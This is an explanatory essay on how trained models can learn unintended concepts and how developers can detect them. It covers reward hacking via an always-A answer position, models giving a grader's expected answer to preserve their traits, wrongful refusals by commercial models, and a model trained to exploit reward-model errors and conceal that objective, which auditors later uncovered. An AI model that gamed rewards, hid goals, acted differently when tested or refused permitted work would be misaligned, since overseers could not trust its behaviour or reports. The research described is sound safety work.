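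A simplified calculation from the paper explains the result. Suppose policy i produces a share wᵢ of the answers and earns an average reward of rᵢ. Training then changes the policy's score, from which its share is computed, at the rate

wᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward of the whole mixture)

If Alice and Bob each have a share of 0.5, and Alice earns 0.6 on set A while Bob earns nothing, the average is 0.3. Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. The formula does not include what Bob would have earned on set B. If two policies both earn the highest reward, the one that starts with the larger share increases its lead, so the model's earlier training determines which one prevails.

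The same approach worked with larger models, including one with 27 billion weights, and with two different collections of questions in place of the artificial labels. In another version, the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's results for that year but not for 2026 or 2027, and then training on tasks from 2026 did not improve its results for 2027. A developer who kept retraining such a model on the latest tasks would therefore never improve its results for the following year.

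Barzdukas and colleagues built the failure into the model beforehand by teaching it both policies. Their experiments show that a model can succeed in training and still fail completely on the same questions elsewhere, but they do not show that ordinary training produces such a mixture. However, a model that can recognise tests has a natural equivalent of the labels.

### When the correct answer is always A

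In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into 1,266 multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer in position A. They then used reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with a reward for choosing the correct option. They had not taught the models a bad policy beforehand, and every reward was accurate, but a model could earn the same reward by solving the problems or by always choosing A. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on the same questions with the options shuffled. The table shows the results for two models on 135 new questions with shuffled options, where guessing would score 25%.

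| | Training with shuffled options | Training with the correct answer always at A |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B** | | |
| Correct answers | 67% | 26% |
| Choice of A | 33% | 99% |
| **Llama 3.1-8B** | | |
| Correct answers | 82% | 31% |
| Choice of A | 26% | 94% |

These models made the same kind of mistake as the network that told stars from moons by their position, but they could write out their reasoning. Some worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. A language model acting as judge found this mismatch in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, but an automatic check of the last number in the reasoning found it in only 19%, so the true frequency is uncertain. In one answer, the model explicitly rejected A in its reasoning before selecting it. The reward depended only on the chosen option, so training did not penalize reasoning that contradicted it.

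The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training with shuffled options. Mishra and colleagues also asked the model to choose between a harmful act and honest work. It picked the harmful act in 84% of attempts when that was option A, and never when it was option B. Someone who saw only the version with the harmful act as option A might have concluded that the model had acquired bad values.

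Larger Qwen models kept solving the problems. They may have solved them well enough from the start to earn nearly the full reward, which would have left little for the shortcut to improve. But Llama 3.1-8B learned the shortcut despite being larger than some of the resistant models, so size alone does not explain the difference. A further 200 training steps with shuffled options restored some models, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time on the questions from other subjects.

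### Models that reason about their own training

A model can also reason in writing about its own training. Barzdukas and colleagues mention recent reports of models that reasoned about whether they were being trained or tested, and about which behaviour the grader would probably score highest.

Suppose such a model believes that one answer is right but that the grader expects another. It might give the expected answer, hoping that training then won't change its honesty. Joe Carlsmith's schemers would reason the same way to preserve their goals, although this model would be trying to preserve a trait its developers want. A model that only wanted a good score would give the same answer and earn the same reward.

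Developers who found such a thought in the model's written reasoning could not be sure that it had caused the answer, because a model's answer can contradict its reasoning, as it did when the Qwen models rejected A and then chose it.

### Artificial data, small models and uncertain measurements

Researchers designed nearly all of these experiments to produce a failure, and language models wrote much of the training data. Zhang and colleagues avoided model-written data by using answers that people had posted to chemistry questions on an online forum. Fine-tuning on the lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, and fine-tuning on the highest-rated ones caused less. Some of what researchers measure as emergent misalignment may therefore come from the model forgetting part of its safety training, which can also happen with harmless data.

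Unplanned cases in commercial models are better evidence that the problem occurs in practice. Ye and colleagues mention that a data set meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it more dishonest, which was discovered only after the model's release. Anthropic omitted that part of the training from the next version. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched several leading models for trained behaviours that appeared in the wrong context. On the prompts it found, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 wrongly refused in 100% of responses, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 1%. Rewording the prompts made little difference. Nobody had trained the models to fail, but the search had selected prompts that caused trouble, so these figures do not apply to ordinary use.

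The small size of the models studied is a stronger objection to some findings than to others. The models in the studies by Ye and colleagues and by Barzdukas and colleagues mostly had one or two billion weights, far fewer than a leading chatbot. The shortcut of choosing A was weaker in the larger Qwen models, but emergent misalignment was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in smaller or older OpenAI models. A more capable model may be better at the intended task, but it may also have more existing concepts that a narrow data set can activate.

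The size of the effect also depends on the question. Zhang and colleagues found that average harmlessness scores after the same fine-tuning ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100 across questions. The model's internal activity in response to each question, measured before fine-tuning, predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in these scores. A rate of 20% on eight selected questions is therefore not an estimate of how often a model would misbehave in normal use.

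Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, raise further doubts about such rates. They cite research in which scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold changed the rate substantially, and in which low scores could reflect a general loss of ability. They therefore built a test with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each combination of model and training data set, they left out items from the data set's domain.

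Domingues and colleagues applied the test to eight open models and 13 data sets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the data sets, they also trained a control model on good answers to the same prompts. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers have an effect beyond that of fine-tuning on the same topics. However, models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways. They ran each combination of model and data set only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

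## How to find out or influence which concept was learned

A model with a perfect test score could still have learned any of several concepts. Developers can narrow these down with examples on which the concepts give different answers, or by training several models that disagree and asking a person which of them is right. They can also look inside the network.

### Examples on which the concepts disagree

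Suppose the packing plant has both finished peach models but has lost track of which one uses the skin and which the cloth. One photograph of a ripe peach on light cloth would tell them apart, because only the skin model would classify it as ripe. If the plant had eight models with eight different rules, three photographs could be enough, provided each one split the remaining models in half. A thousand models would need about ten.

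A photograph that the intended and unintended concepts would label differently can have more influence when it is used to choose between finished models than when it is used in training. The choice can depend on that photograph alone, whereas training also has to reduce the errors on all the others.

The two models can also help to find the photographs worth labelling. If one peach in a hundred lies on the unexpected cloth, someone who labels photographs at random will have to label about a hundred to find such a peach. Software can instead run both models on unlabelled photographs and select the ones where their answers differ.

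These tests require someone to guess beforehand which unintended concept the model may have learned. A photographer who lays a ripe peach on light cloth already suspects that the background matters. If every ripe peach in the collection also had a leaf, and the new one has a leaf too, the photograph can expose a model that uses the cloth but not one that uses the leaf. Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels and lengthening the episodes in Monster Gridworld worked because the researchers knew what to vary. Inoculation prompting also requires this knowledge, because developers have to describe the unwanted behaviour to ask for it.

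Sometimes people know the rival concept but cannot label the examples that would separate it from the intended one. For example, an engineer who overlooks timing bugs cannot use them to tell an honest model from one that simulates the engineer's evaluation. The engineer would need another way to find the bugs, such as running the code thousands of times until one appears.

### Models trained to disagree

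Training can help search for rival concepts. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) imagine a collection of pictures in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Their method, DivDis, gives one network two output layers, or *heads*, on top of the same lower layers. It trains both heads to classify the labelled pictures correctly, and to make predictions independent of each other on a second, unlabelled set drawn from the situations the network will face later. One head may then respond to the animal and the other to the background. A person labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the developers keep the head that gets more of them right.

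The loss has three parts:

cross-entropy of both heads + λ₁ × mutual information + λ₂ × imbalance

The two λs are numbers that set how much the second and third parts count. *Mutual information* measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. Suppose the unlabelled set contains equal numbers of all four combinations of skin and cloth:

| What the two heads respond to | Same answer | Mutual information |
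|---|---|---|
| Both to the skin | 100% of peaches | 1 bit |
| One to the skin, the other to the skin with the answers reversed | 0% | 1 bit |
| One to the skin, the other to the cloth | 50% | 0 bits |

Penalising agreement alone would favour the reversed head, even though it has found no new cue. Penalising mutual information avoids this, because a reversed head shares as much information with the other head as a copy would. The imbalance term prevents another useless solution, in which one head gives every unlabelled peach the same answer and so shares no information with the other head.

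Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of water birds and land birds, after removing every training picture in which the background did not match the bird. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for a pair of networks trained separately in the ordinary way. Choosing between the two ordinary networks with extra labels raised the figure only to 36.0%. Such a choice helps only if one of the networks has learned the intended concept, and presumably both had learned to use the background.

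DivDis also needed few labels. With four labelled pictures from the new situations, it did better than two methods that trained further on 128 such pictures. In another task, each input joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, and in training a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. One label was enough to pick the better head. A heat map of one training picture would also have been enough, since it showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle.

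DivDis did much worse on the celebrity photographs. It reached 55.0% on the worst group, while the best competing method reached 81.1%. But that method needed group labels to choose its settings. Without them, it fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%. DivDis is therefore most useful when nobody has yet identified the misleading cue.

The method still depends on unlabelled pictures in which skin and cloth predict different labels. If all the new peaches lie on the expected cloth, a head's predictions can't show that it uses the cloth. Even if a tenth of them lie on the other cloth, the predictions of a skin head and a cloth head share 0.53 bits of mutual information, so the penalty on mutual information can push the heads away from the concepts the developers want to compare. Two heads can also offer only two concepts. Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads on a toy problem with points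 on a plane, and together these covered the straight boundaries that fitted the data, but a large network could learn far more varied rules.

### Letting a person choose the goal

The same idea can separate two goals. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on *CoinRun* levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent then explored, without receiving any reward, 50 levels where the coin was in random places, and recorded what it saw during the first 50 time steps of each. An algorithm called ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two hypotheses about what earned the reward. One corresponded to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end.

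A person could look at one typical image for each hypothesis and choose between them, which takes a single bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps, using the chosen hypothesis to reward itself. A "prudent" version had no human help and pursued the average of both goals. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels and compared them with a simple program that keeps moving right:

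| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that always goes right | 55.50% |
| Agent with standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE agent pursuing both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a person's choice | 71.70% |

The behaviour changed as well as the score. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

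Armstrong and colleagues present this as a solution to the CoinRun problem, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. They did not compare it with an agent trained on randomly placed coins from the start, so it is unclear how many misses come from the wrong goal and how many from monsters and pits. ACE is also proprietary, so others can't easily find out why it produced exactly the two hypotheses that people already had in mind. CoinRun was a convenient case because a person can recognise both goals from a picture. A language model's possible goals may be impossible to show in a picture, and a person who reads descriptions of two of them may not be able to tell which is safe.

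### Networks that agree on every input

You can distinguish the skin model from the cloth model by testing them on a photograph that they classify differently, but this method doesn't work for two networks that give the same answer to every possible input and differ only in how they compute it.

Suppose a peach model ignores the cloth and multiplies the skin cue by two weights in a row. One network has weights 2 and 2, and another has weights 8 and 0.5, so both give ripe skin a score of 4. They give the same score to every peach, but they respond differently to changes in their weights. If a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbs each weight, the score for ripe skin typically shifts by 0.28 in the first network and by 0.80 in the second. A small training step on the same photograph also moves the second network's score about eight times as far as the first's.

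Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general case for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear units. A change to the second layer can undo any reversible change to the first, so the activity between the layers can take almost any form without affecting the output. For a task that involved placing items in a hierarchy, they found weights for which the internal activity, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. They did something similar with an ordinary nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits. Its internal activity for 1,024 training images formed two elephants, and its classifications of the training images stayed the same.

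Tolerance of noise in the weights rules out such arbitrary internals, but low error on new data and tolerance of noise in the inputs do not. In the linear networks, the solutions least affected by noise in the weights all have internal activity that reflects the structure of the task. Researchers therefore can't infer that two networks do the same thing because their activity is similar, or that their activity is similar because they do the same thing, unless they know what kind of solution each network has reached.

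*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw pictures of a skull that look the same. The first was bred on Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked from a screen of 15 and a program made altered copies of the networks that had drawn them. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so a finished picture shows the network's output for every input it can receive. The second network had the same architecture, but the researchers started it from random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

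The bred network produces symmetric patterns in its early layers and builds both sides of the skull from them. The trained network assembles the skull from a patchwork of irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only in the last layer. When the researchers varied single weights in the bred network, the mouth opened wider or one eye winked. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture and nearly always broke its symmetry.

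If someone trains the bred network further, a step that changes the left side of the skull it draws will usually change the right side too, while the trained, patchwork network would have to learn the change twice. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have similar flaws. They report that the language model GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-3 is an old model, and they acknowledge that such signs become harder to find in newer ones. Their main evidence comes from a few pictures drawn by tiny networks, and the bred and trained networks differ in their whole history, so comparing them does not isolate what made the bred one tidy.

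Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained 20 pairs of small networks, varying only the training history within each pair. Both networks in a pair started with identical weights. One learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same sequence. In 16 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their internal activity still differed. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the difference had not shrunk after 50,000 updates of shared training.

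These pairs did not agree on every input. After the 50,000 updates, each network got about 1.6% of the test images wrong, but partners disagreed on 2.9% of the images, so they must have made most of their mistakes on different ones. Despite their equal accuracy, the partners therefore differed in behaviour as well as internally. The internal difference had a small practical effect when Mutlu trained new output layers on top of the frozen networks. With 50 labelled examples per digit, networks with one history were on average 0.58 percentage points more accurate than those with the other. With 500 examples, the gap was only 0.09 points.

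### Probes and interventions

To find out whether a network contains a particular concept, researchers usually train a simple function, called a *probe*, to predict the concept from the network's internal activity. If a linear probe can predict from this activity whether a peach is ripe, the network holds that information in an accessible form.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) explain in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that finding a concept inside a model with a simple probe can mean little, because the concept may have been just as easy to read from the input. For example, simple counts of which words occur together contain a rough map of geography and social relations, so finding such a map inside a language model does not prove that the model worked it out. They recommend checking whether an equally simple probe succeeds on the raw input.

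A network can also contain a concept without using it. The cloth model receives the skin cue, so a probe would detect ripe skin in it without error. To find out whether the model relies on the skin cue, one has to change the cue and measure how the score changes. Reversing the skin cue for a ripe peach on dark cloth lowers the score from 4 to 3.2, and the answer is still "ripe". Reversing the cloth cue instead lowers the score to −3.2. A network trained on Amazon reviews had a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Later work questioned how much the network used that unit for its predictions, and this remains unclear.

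An *intervention* is an experiment that changes a network's internal activity. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one that replaces activity from one input with activity from another. For example, a language model might read "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave the keys to", where the next word should be "Anna". A second text repeats Anna's name instead, so the next word should be "Tom". The researchers copy the activity of a few components from the second text into the model's processing of the first. If the model now prefers "Tom", those components carry the information that determines the answer.

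This method was used to compare ten training runs of one language model that differed only in the random seed. The model from one run carried the answer to a task in a single attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text), while the model from another needed five. Their accuracy was 99% and 97%, so testing only their answers would hardly have distinguished them.

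He and colleagues also calculated how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a network's internals. If the permitted risk of accepting a false claim is α, the average number is at least

log(1/α) / D

where D is the information that one trial provides for telling the real network from the most similar one in which the claim is false. With a risk of 5%, log(1/α) is about 3, so if each trial provides 0.01 units of information, at least 300 trials are necessary. For two networks that agree on every input, D is zero as long as researchers only observe answers, and no number of questions will help. In one such pair, recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

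He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims about language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, including one about the mechanism by which a model refuses requests. When they used a less careful method, simple estimates from 100 prompts, false but nearly true claims passed 38% of the time. But somebody has to state each claim before it can be tested, for example that three particular heads carry the answer, so the method does not search for goals that nobody has thought of.

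### Searching for a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested such a search in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a language model an objective that its developers would not want, which was to please reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed errors of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors. It exploited the other five too, which is good evidence that it had learned a general objective and not only a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

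Four teams that did not know the objective had three days to investigate the model for worrying behaviour and its causes. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it. They combined unusual prompts with searches of the data and a tool that splits a network's internal activity into recognisable features. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

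Because only one team was in that position, the experiment cannot establish how much the extra access helped. It does show that people can sometimes find an objective without knowing it in advance. The task was easier than a real audit in one important way, because the training data included documents describing the errors the model exploited. When an objective arises by accident, like the CoinRun agent's habit of going right, there is no such description in the training data. Even planted objectives can escape detection, and He and colleagues cite later studies in which audits missed mechanisms that researchers had deliberately added.

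### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI companies have to make such judgements about models they already use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the particular training that the current models received, and the results of alignment tests. From any one of these alone, the report concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify "very unlikely" only if they do not all fail for the same reason. A model that recognises tests could weaken more than one of them, and the report acknowledges that this ability may be more common than Anthropic believes. It also acknowledges that misalignment which appears only in certain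 contexts may be harder to find than expected.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed this part of the report. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and describe their assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

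Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Limited capabilities become a weaker reason to think models are safe as models become more capable, even if the tests give the same results.
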